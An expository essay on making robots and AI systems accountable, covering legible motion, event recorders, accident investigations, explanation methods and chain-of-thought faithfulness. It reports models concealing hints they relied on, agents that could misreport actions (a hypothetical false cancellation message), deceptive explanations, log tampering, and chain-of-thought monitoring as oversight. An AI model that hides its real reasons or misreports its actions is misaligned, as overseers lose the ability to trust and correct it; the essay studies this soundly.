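All this assumes that the observer knows the robot's goal. If she doesn't, she has to infer it from the robot's movement, and the movement she would expect if she knew the goal may be a poor clue to it. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) separate two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer would expect given the goal, and legible if it lets her infer the goal quickly and confidently.

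Suppose two ward doors are six metres apart and the robot starts ten metres from each. An observer thinks the robot is equally likely to be heading for either door, and expects it to waste as little distance as possible. If only distance in metres matters, each extra metre of waste makes a goal less likely by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, in the researchers' model. The robot heads straight for the left door. After four metres it has six left, but it would need another 7.1 to reach the right door, for a total of 11.1. A robot bound for the right door would therefore have wasted 1.1 metres, so the odds favour the left door by *e*^1.1, or three to one, which is a probability of 75%.

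If the robot swings out to the left, after 4.2 metres it is 6 metres from the left door and 7.5 metres from the right one. It has travelled 0.2 metres farther than necessary if it is going left and 1.7 metres farther if it is going right, so the odds that it is going left rise to *e*^1.5, a probability of 82%. The detour makes the path more legible, but also less predictable to someone who already knows where the robot is going.

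In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) report the experiment in full. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos in which a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects that stood close together. The reach followed either a direct path or one that exaggerated its direction. Some participants knew the goal, imagined and drew the path they expected, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

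The direct path matched expectations better by 0.8 points on average. The exaggerated path scored higher on a combined measure of speed and correctness, with 6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and the choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The predictability result held for the dot and the human but not for HERB.

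Exaggeration also stops helping at some point. In a second experiment with 297 usable responses, bending the dot's path further made it easier to read, but only up to a moderate bend. The researchers then showed 90 people the first half of a path. Those who saw the most extreme bend were less confident about the dot's goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think it was heading for neither object.

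Later studies suggest that legible motion is useful when people work with a robot. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, found that legible and predictable motion improved performance, trust and comfort in a physical task that a person and a robot did together. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people shared control with a robot that had to guess which goal they wanted. When the robot moved to reveal its guess, users put in 27% less effort because they could hand over control sooner, but the task took 11.1 seconds rather than 9.9. For the porter, the side on which the robot will pass him may matter more than its destination. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares these two kinds of signal in hallways. Its title indicates that the effects also depend on whether people are distracted, which is one reason for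 caution.

Planning researchers use "predictable" in a special sense. In the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, a plan is predictable if an observer who has seen it begin can tell how it will continue. If two routes to the ward are equally quick, staff would find either explicable, but they couldn't predict which the robot would take.

### Whose expectations, and for what reasons?

The corridor formula depends on the staff's model, which the robot cannot observe. Suppose its designer sets α to 5 and assumes that the staff think the side corridor is 30 seconds slower. The robot then takes the main corridor, which scores 200, over the side corridor, which scores 240. If the staff actually think the difference is only five seconds, the side corridor should have scored 115, and the robot has wasted almost two minutes to satisfy an expectation that hardly anyone held.

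The paper on Fetch assumes that the robot has the observer's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for assistive robots, since few users would want to spell out everything they believe. It instead uses a language model to infer from the user's question where the user's model differs from the robot's. This saves the user a lot of work, but the inference can be wrong, and the robot would then correct a mistake the user had not made.

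Different observers also expect different things. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. A robot that learns from a crowd may therefore conform to an average that matches no one person's expectations. In the hospital, a porter who has just walked past the blockage expects the side corridor while the ward manager expects the main one, and no route can match both expectations. An announcement works better here because it corrects the manager's expectation and only tells the porter what he already knows.

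Some of the mismatch may disappear by itself. The survey suggests that people may need explicable behaviour less as they get used to an agent's quirks. For example, staff who see the robot take the side corridor every day will come to expect it. Legible motion should stay useful for longer, because people may still not know which of two doors a familiar robot is heading for.

A more serious problem is that a system can behave as expected for a bad reason. The bracket in the formula depends only on the plan and the observer's beliefs, so a robot that takes the main corridor because its sensors show that the way is clear scores the same as one that takes it because a map update failed to load. The observer may even be wrong about the goal. According to the survey, an agent can do what people expect while pursuing something else. For example, a robot could deliver every medicine by the expected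 route while recording the face of everyone it passes.

Explanations can mislead in the same way. The paper on Fetch notes that a planner could deceive people if it were allowed to offer corrections that contradict the robot's model. The message "Main corridor blocked" would make the side corridor look sensible even if nothing was in the way. The paper rules this out by requiring explanations to agree with the robot's model, but that model may itself be wrong. If the map still shows a blockage that porters cleared an hour ago, the robot's message is false even though it meets the requirement. To tell an outdated map from a deliberate falsehood, an investigator would need to know what the map contained when the robot gave the message.

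## What must be recorded so that an action can be reconstructed?

To explain a false "main corridor blocked" message, an investigator needs to know what the robot's map contained, who last changed it, and what the robot sensed, decided and did that afternoon. People use "traceability" for both the record of changes to the map and the record of the robot's activity, although the two are made at different times.

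A system's provenance is the history of its data, code, model versions, settings and design decisions, and it exists before the system acts. Definitions of traceability often concern this history. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues say the word comes from logistics, where it means being able to follow goods through every step of their production. They also quote the EU's expert group, which applies it to a system's data, development and deployment. Even complete provenance records may not show what a system did at a particular time, such as where a robot was at three o'clock. That requires an event record, which the system must make as it acts because nobody can create one later.

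### How an event recorder works

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that the box is called "ethical" because it would be unethical not to have one. The box collects data from the robot's sensors, decision-making software and motors.

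*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. The recorder holds one record about the robot, including its manufacturer and the contact details of a responsible person. It adds operational records, each stamped with the date and time. By default it stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera image perhaps every ten, and a user's command whenever one arrives. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code computed from the contents, which lets a reader detect corrupted data. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest operational record.

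Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. A drawback, noted in a footnote to the draft, is that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own recorder to answer "why did you just do that?"

The decision is usually the most valuable entry for an investigator. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield describes how he built this entry for the e-puck, a small robot. He began with a code, such as 2 for "turn left". Adding an angle gives [2, 40], a left turn of 40 degrees, and he could then add a reason, "avoid obstacle right". The draft standard makes the reason, the decision and even the robot's version number optional, although an investigator needs the version number to connect the event record to the provenance. A recorder could therefore meet the draft's requirements with operational records that contained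 little more than the time.

Errors in recorded times can make a log hard to interpret. In the draft's sample log, a "Run" command is timestamped almost eleven seconds earlier than the record before it. This is presumably a copying error, but an investigator who found it in a real log would have to consider whether a clock had jumped or somebody had edited the file.

### A log of the robot's turn

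Suppose the delivery robot was running software version 4.2 with map 118, and its recorder stored these entries:

| Time | Sensed | Did | Chose (and rejected) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:02:06 | Nothing within 8 m ahead | Displayed "main corridor blocked, turning left" | Side corridor, 90 s (main corridor, 200 s) | Map 118: main corridor blocked |
| 15:02:10 | Nothing within 8 m ahead | Turned left | | |
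| 15:02:14 | Object 6 m ahead, approaching | Stopped | Stop (continue) | Object in path |
| 15:02:18 | Object 2 m ahead, not moving | Stayed where it was | Wait (reverse out) | Object is a linen cart, 58%; carts give way |
| 15:03:05 | Object moving away | Drove on | Continue (wait) | Path clear |

With only the "sensed" and "did" columns, the investigator can tell where the robot went and that it detected something six metres away and stopped, but not why it turned. It may have turned because of a real blockage beyond the scanner's range, an error in the map, or a command from a remote operator. She also cannot tell whether it stayed in front of the trolley because its software selected that action or because it was stuck.

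The column of choices rules out some of these possibilities. The robot compared two routes and took the one it estimated to be faster, so no operator sent it. It also considered reversing but decided to wait. She still doesn't know where the figure of 200 seconds came from or why waiting seemed better. The column of reasons shows that the figure came from a blockage marked on the map, and that the robot chose to wait because it mistook the patient's trolley for a linen cart.

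The event record traces the turn only as far as map 118, so the investigator checks the map's change history. Suppose the estates department marked the corridor as blocked the evening before, for a floor repair, and removed the mark in map 119 at 14:05 on the day of the turn. The robot was still using map 118 because the supplier had set it months earlier to load new maps only at night, and that setting led to the turn. The change history alone would have shown that the robot's map was an hour out of date, but not that the robot had relied on the outdated mark.

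She can test this conclusion by rerunning version 4.2 of the route planner with map 119. If the planner now estimates 60 seconds for the main corridor and 90 for the side corridor, the robot would have gone straight on with this map, so the old map caused the turn. Winfield and colleagues recommend this kind of test as part of why-because analysis, in which investigators work backwards from an accident and ask, for each supposed cause, whether the effect would have happened without it.

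Their fictional example shows how much a log can leave out. An elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and her assistance robot does not call for help. Its recorder has no entry for the fall, but it has entries for a lost connection to the sensors in her home, erroneous camera data, and the robot's spoken requests for help with the connection. No recorder would have stored the probable cause of the bad camera data. The investigation team learns it from the cleaner, who wiped the robot with disinfectant every week because the housing complex required it. For similar reasons, the volunteer investigators in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) read the robot's log and also interviewed the injured person and witnesses of a staged accident.

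### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

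| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the neighbouring lane and nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
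| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

These entries are hard to understand without knowing the rules the engineers had written. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

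At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and could have stopped in roughly 42 metres within the software's limits on braking. At 1.2 seconds, when the software first detected an emergency, the car needed about 40 metres to stop and had only about 22. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had included because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After that second, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, because its designers had not allowed hard braking merely to make a collision less severe. A recorder that stored data every two seconds could have missed everything from the detection of the emergency to the alarm.

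Video from inside the car completed the reconstruction. It showed the operator looking down, towards where she had put her phone, from six seconds until about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. Part of the case against Uber came from decisions made before the trip, such as its engineers' decision to switch off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements.

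The NTSB checked the records against other evidence. Uber's data on the car's movement agreed with separate data from Volvo's control units. Investigators also visited the site at the same hour as the crash and could see considerably farther than the video suggested. The video shows the woman emerging from darkness about two seconds before impact, so on its own it seems to excuse the operator.

### San Francisco, 2023

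Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of data. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had good records of another accident but did not fully report what was in them. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped briefly, and then pulled forward about six metres with her underneath.

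The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the sequence in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, with confidential passages redacted. Just before impact, the car's laser scanners detected only the woman's raised leg. The software classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over rather than make an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. As with the hospital robot, the explanation required both the sensor data and the history of a map. In a recall notice, Cruise acknowledged that its cars might also pull over in this way after other collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground.

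The filing also contains a report by Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, about what the company knew and told others. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators that day. In those meetings, staff didn't mention the dragging and instead tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. Even with a good connection, they would have had to notice the dragging in one of nine panes.

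Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. NHTSA received the video the same day, but Cruise did not correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the accident. NHTSA asserted that the company knew about the dragging when it filed both reports.

Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM, found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, but Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

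Cruise's records of its own conduct were worse than those of the car. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but could not conclusively establish which video Cruise had shown to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The law firm could tell who had opened the database of photographs from the scene, but not which photographs they had looked at. To establish accountability, investigators need records of what people viewed and disclosed as much as they need sensor data.

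### Katy, 2026

In June 2026, a Tesla traveling at more than 70 miles per hour on a residential street in Katy, Texas, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator, as Condon (2026) reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*. The pedal was at 100%, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The driver may have been right that the software was on, but a record of only that fact would not have shown that he overrode it. Where people and software share control, a useful record also includes what the person did.

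Outsiders often cannot check such conclusions. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) again questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

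### Software agents

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) presents the ethical black box, an event recorder, as a design pattern for AI systems in general, not only for vehicles and robots. The things to record include the operator's behaviour and the effects of decisions.

Suppose the hospital uses an agent built on a language model to schedule deliveries. The agent reads requests from the wards and acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out. It tells a nurse that it has cancelled a delivery, but the robot arrives anyway. The agent may never have sent the cancellation, or the dispatch software may have rejected it. To distinguish these cases, investigators need separate log entries for the tool call, the response to it and the message to the nurse. The log should also contain the instructions and documents given to the model, whose permissions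 the agent used, and whether anyone approved the action. A link to a document is not enough, because somebody may edit the document later.

Provenance is harder to record for such an agent than for the robot. A provider may put a new model behind an unchanged name, so the hospital should log the exact version. Even then, the hospital may be unable to rerun that version once the provider has withdrawn it. The hospital's own changes to the agent's instructions or tools can alter its behaviour just as much, so they need version numbers too.

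Running the same version again doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, small rounding differences between computers can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and one different word early in a long task may lead to quite different actions later. If an agent omits the cancellation in 2% of runs, an investigator who repeats the task 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing the fault. Repeated runs can help estimate how often a fault occurs, but an investigator can establish what happened on the day only if the hospital saved the model's outputs and the tools' responses at the time.

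When several agents are involved, each agent's log can show only sensible actions, given the information it had. Suppose a cleaning agent closes the main corridor at 15:00, a bed-management agent sends a patient through the side corridor, and a delivery agent sends the robot the same way. To reconstruct how the robot and patient met, an investigator needs to know which message prompted which action, so every message needs an identifier that the agents copy into their later log entries. Timestamps alone may not be enough. If two computers' clocks differ by three seconds, the investigator cannot use them to determine the order of events one second apart.

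Somebody also has to search the right records. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts, for example, missed one of the four intrusions by Claude models.

### What a full log costs, and what it leaves unexplained

The most obvious drawback of recording is the storage it requires. Winfield and Jirotka cite a report that Google's self-driving car gathered nearly a gigabyte of data every second, or about 3.6 terabytes an hour. The hospital robot needs far less. If it saves one image every ten seconds, at the size given in the draft standard's example, the images take up about 2.7 gigabytes a day.

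Recorders save space by overwriting old data. Winfield and colleagues note that a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. That is reasonable if people notice a crash at once, but the delivery robot hit nothing, and the ward manager might not complain until three days later. The hospital could keep images for a few days and text entries for much longer. At 300 bytes every two seconds, the text would take up under five gigabytes a year.

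Privacy is a reason to record less, because the images would include patients on trolleys and the position data would let managers track how fast each porter works. The hospital could store only the label "linen cart" and delete the picture, but the investigator could not then discover that the object was a patient. A compromise is to encrypt the images and release them only to an inquiry, which requires deciding beforehand who may open an inquiry.

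Logs also attract attackers, since an agent's tool calls may contain passwords and a robot's log reveals the layout of the building. People with something to hide may want to alter the logs. The checksum in the draft standard protects against accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who can change a record can also compute a new checksum. A stronger method is to compute a cryptographic code for each record from its contents and the previous record's code, and to deposit the latest code with an outside body at regular intervals. Anyone who then changed an old record would have to change every later code, and the result would no longer match the outside copy. This method cannot prevent the robot from storing a false entry. Checking whether the reasons a system logs are its real ones is a separate problem, and it is especially difficult for language models.

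Even a complete and accurate log may not explain the action. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicts that a recorder of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible if the robot reasons with explicit rules, as the Uber car did when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. But suppose the hospital robot's "linen cart, 58%" came from a neural network. The hospital could store every number in the network and reproduce the 58% exactly, and the investigator would still not know why the network classified a patient's trolley as a linen cart. If she suspected the white blanket, she would have to edit it out of the image and run the network again to find out.

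## When can people understand how a system works or why it acted?

If the investigator replaces the white blanket in the robot's camera image with a blue one and the network now returns "patient trolley", she can report that the blanket's colour affected the result. This is less useful to the engineer who has to repair the network, because he also needs to know whether white sheets and nurses' uniforms have the same effect. The patient may be satisfied with the explanation that the robot mistook him for laundry.

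Whether a system is intelligible therefore depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. The porter understands the robot well enough to get past it if he can tell when it will give way, but he may still not understand it well enough to repair it. The P7001 draft follows the same idea by setting separate requirements for users, certifiers and investigators. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) suggests that what belongs in an explanation may depend on the recipient's aims and background knowledge. It proposes starting with the few most relevant considerations and adding others on request, because someone who gets everything at once has to work out which parts matter.

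### Explaining the whole model or one output

Engineers can explain a whole model (a global method) by fitting a small decision tree to thousands of its outputs, or by varying one input across its range and plotting the average output. Two common methods explain a single output (local methods). An attribution divides the output among the inputs, while a counterfactual gives a change that would have altered it. For example, a refused loan applicant would have passed the threshold with 5,000 more in income.

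Before a system acts, people mostly need global methods because they don't yet know which cases will come up. Afterwards they have a particular case to explain, and a global account can miss what happened in it. Suppose a lender's network adds 30 points for applicants over 60 who own a home and subtracts 30 for those who rent. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect of being over 60 is zero, even though age may have decided the outcome for many of these applicants.

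The match between method and time is only rough. Before the first delivery, a certifier can apply a local method to invented cases, such as a trolley with a white blanket. After the incident, the investigator needs a global method to find out how common the mistake is. If the network mislabels one white-blanketed trolley in three, the hospital should take the robot out of service that day, but if the rate is one in 10,000, making the robot reverse out whenever it is unsure may be enough.

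### Dividing up a credit score

The published credit rule starts at 300 points, adds 2 per thousand of income, and subtracts 40 per missed payment. The refused applicant earns 40,000 and has missed one payment, so her score is 300 + 80 − 40 = 340. Suppose applicants on average earn 50,000 and have missed 0.5 payments, for an average score of 300 + 100 − 20 = 380. Of the 40 points separating her from the average, 20 come from her lower income (2 × (40 − 50) = −20) and 20 from her missed payment (−40 × (1 − 0.5) = −20).

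The two parts add up exactly to the difference, but the result depends on whom the lender compares her with.

| Comparison | Score | Due to income | Due to missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (50,000; 0.5 missed) | 380 | −20 | −20 |
| Applicant who only just passes (45,000; 1 missed) | 350 | −10 | 0 |
| Applicant with her income and no missed payments | 380 | 0 | −40 |

All three rows are faithful to the rule. A lender could choose the last row to blame her payment record, or the second to blame her salary. The second row is more useful to her than the first because it contains the pay rise she needs, while the first involves half a missed payment, which is impossible. An attribution is hard to interpret without its baseline, the case it uses for comparison.

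The calculation is more complicated if the inputs interact. Suppose the lender doubles the penalty for a missed payment to 80 points for anyone earning less than 45,000. The applicant's score drops to 300, which is 80 below the average applicant's. To divide up the 80 points, one can start from the average applicant and change one input at a time. Lowering the income first removes 40 points, and then raising the missed payments from 0.5 to 1 removes another 40. In the other order, the missed payments remove 20 points and the income removes 60. A common solution is to average over all the orders, which gives −50 for income and −30 for missed payments. These averages are called Shapley values, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised them to divide the gains of cooperation among the players of a game.

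### Why the same exercise only approximates a deep network

Two inputs can be tried in only two orders, but an image divided into 100 patches has about 10³⁰ combinations of patches to keep or remove, so attribution tools try a sample and estimate the rest. Each removed patch also has to be replaced with something. Replacing the blanket with a grey square produces an image unlike any in the network's training data, and the output may change because of the square rather than because the blanket is missing.

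Other tools explain a simpler model in place of the network. LIME, as Baum and colleagues describe it, fits a simple model to the complex one's behavior on inputs similar to the one in question, and then explains the simple model. This would lose nothing for the original credit rule, since each extra thousand of income adds two points at every income. But a network's score can rise at different rates at different incomes. Suppose a network also gives the applicant 340, and its score rises by two points per thousand of income up to 43,000 and then levels off. A line fitted close to her case predicts 350 at 45,000, so she waits for a pay rise and applies again. The network gives her 346, and the lender refuses her again.

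Such approximations can still reveal serious faults. Baum and colleagues give the example of an image classifier whose "wolf" label depends on the snow in the picture. If the snow is highlighted, an engineer can tell that something is wrong without exact numbers.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

People can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the output changes. If the blanket caused the label "linen cart", making the blanket blue should change the label or at least lower its 58% score, and repainting the wall should not. Because the network was close to undecided at 58%, almost any edit might have tipped it, so the investigator should compare the change to the blanket with other edits of about the same size.

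A negative result is also ambiguous. Either the white blanket or the trolley's metal frame might be enough for the network to produce the label. Changing the blanket would then have no effect, because the frame alone would be enough.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered to a classification. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. A map that explains what the network learned should then change beyond recognition. With some popular methods, the map hardly changed and still outlined the object, much as a simple edge detector would. People had found these maps convincing because the outlines were where a person would look. Other methods passed, but this showed only that their maps depended on the network, which is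 a minimal requirement for an explanation.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a black box in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. For example, if a small decision tree agrees with a lender's neural network on 95% of applicants, the other 5% get an explanation of a decision the lender didn't make. Even when the tree and the network agree, they may do so for different reasons. Rudin also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate, at least for data whose variables are already meaningful, such as income and missed payments. Her argument is very strong for credit scoring but harder to apply to camera images, where no single pixel is meaningful.

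Both results predate today's language models. Research in 2025 and 2026 has produced larger readable models, which gives Rudin's argument some support. It has also extended faithfulness tests from highlighted pixels to sentences, because many models now write pages of reasoning before they answer, and this text already looks like an explanation.

### Causes and reasons

If a worn wheel makes the robot drift left, the wear is a cause of the turn but not the robot's reason for turning. On the afternoon of the incident, the robot turned because map 118 showed a blockage, which is the kind of reason a person could also have acted on.

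Philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason, and Baum and colleagues apply the distinction to software. A normative reason is a fact that favours an action. A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent relied on, whether or not it was true, as when somebody eats spinach for its iron although it is a poor source of iron. The blockage on the map was a motivating reason but not a normative one, because the corridor was clear. Baum and colleagues count a piece of information as a program's motivating reason if it plays the right role in producing the output. They don't assume that the program is aware of its reasons.

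They are interested in a system's reasons because knowing them can affect what a person is responsible for. In their main example, a human resources manager called Herbert uses an accredited system that ranks job applicants. It ranks April, a Black woman, too low because of her race and gender, and Herbert follows its advice and rejects her. On a widely held view, people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he can't know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination. An explanation could change this even if the system relied on her college and postcode rather than directly on her race, because Herbert might recognise a historically Black college and become suspicious.

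In a second version, Herbert has put April among his top three candidates and the system has left her out. The system may be biased, or its advice may reflect the fact that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained advice is pointless when Herbert and the system agree and undermines his responsibility when they disagree. They add that trusting whichever has the better track record may not settle a disagreement, because the records may be equally good and it is hard to establish how well anyone has picked the best applicant from a pool.

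To settle the disagreement, Herbert needs to know which facts the system relied on and how it used them. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system no longer counts Yale in her favour and also treats the bribe as evidence against her integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about Yale but thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. A counterfactual explanation ("without the bribe, the system would have recommended her") would be true, but Herbert couldn't tell from it which of the two roles the bribe had played.

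The argument has a weak point when applied to real networks. Baum and colleagues want explanations to contain the information that actually contributed to the output, and they rule out confabulation. Yet for black boxes they accept reasons taken from a simpler model that imitates the system in similar cases. If the reason taken from that model is April's work experience, but her postcode made the difference, Herbert will wrongly think he knows what he is doing. A list of reasons can support his responsibility only if it accurately reflects what led to the output.

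Herbert also needs the explanation at the right time, after the system makes its recommendation and before he acts on it. An explanation that arrives during April's lawsuit may help her, but it comes too late to inform his decision. Baum and colleagues accept that some systems, such as driverless cars, may not have time to hand a decision over to a person and explain it, and that a gap in responsibility may sometimes be tolerable in those cases.

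### Can a language model's written reasoning explain its answer?

A language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, reads like a list of motivating reasons, but whether the model relied on them is an empirical question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for signs of unfaithful reasoning, which misrepresents how the model reached its answer, on standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives reasoning for the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as "yes" both to whether the main corridor is longer than the side corridor and to whether it is shorter. Models that produce long reasoning before they answer were more faithful, but not entirely.

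*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a more controlled test. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had very probably caused the change, so a faithful explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate faithfulness. When reward-based training taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

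Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public. The models answered 498 questions, and in 10,276 cases they switched to the hinted wrong answer. They mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate varied greatly with the kind of hint but little with the size of the model.

| Hint | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
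|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a judge that used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The scores depend on the judge, since a second method of scoring the same cases raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. Such a percentage is therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general, though both studies found that models often leave out an influence that changed their answer.

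Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. That may be too strong, since the prompt asked them to select one option and a short answer leaves out most things. Still, a person who sees only the answer usually misses the influence.

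A model can mention a consideration in its reasoning without relying on it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model relies on each step of its reasoning. They stopped the model after each step, let it continue 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step matters if it changes that proportion. In two similar steps of one geometry problem, the model remarked that it might have made an error. The first step had no effect, while the second, which led the model to find a wrong sign, raised the proportion from about 52% to 94%.

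In one small model, fewer than 2% of the reasoning steps mattered by this measure, and other language models were poor at identifying them from the text. Specially trained models did fairly well when the small model's answer was wrong, but when it was right they reached only 10 to 20% of the best score possible given the measurement noise. Fewer responses contained a step that mattered when the researchers added a cue suggesting the answer. On 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal conflict, the share fell from 58% to 15%.

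Du and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can miss essential steps. If a model works out 7 × 8 correctly every time, writing "56" doesn't raise its chances of success, although the answer depends on it. So a step that scores zero may have no effect on the answer, or it may be essential but always done correctly. Most of the experiments also used small models and mathematics problems, and frontier models may differ.

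### Written reasoning before and after an action

A system's written reasoning can be useful for some purposes even if it leaves out part of what led to a decision. Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent writes "dispatch is not responding, so I will tell the nurse the delivery is cancelled". A monitor (a person or another model) that reads this can stop the message before the nurse gets it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warn that it will miss some misbehaviour and that developers could lose the ability to do it through their own choices. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

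Like the message on the robot's panel, this kind of transparency is ex ante, but it comes only shortly before the action. It helps anyone who can block the next step. It is less useful to a hospital deciding whether to use the agent at all, though staff could read the reasoning from a few hundred trial runs to learn what kinds of shortcuts to expect.

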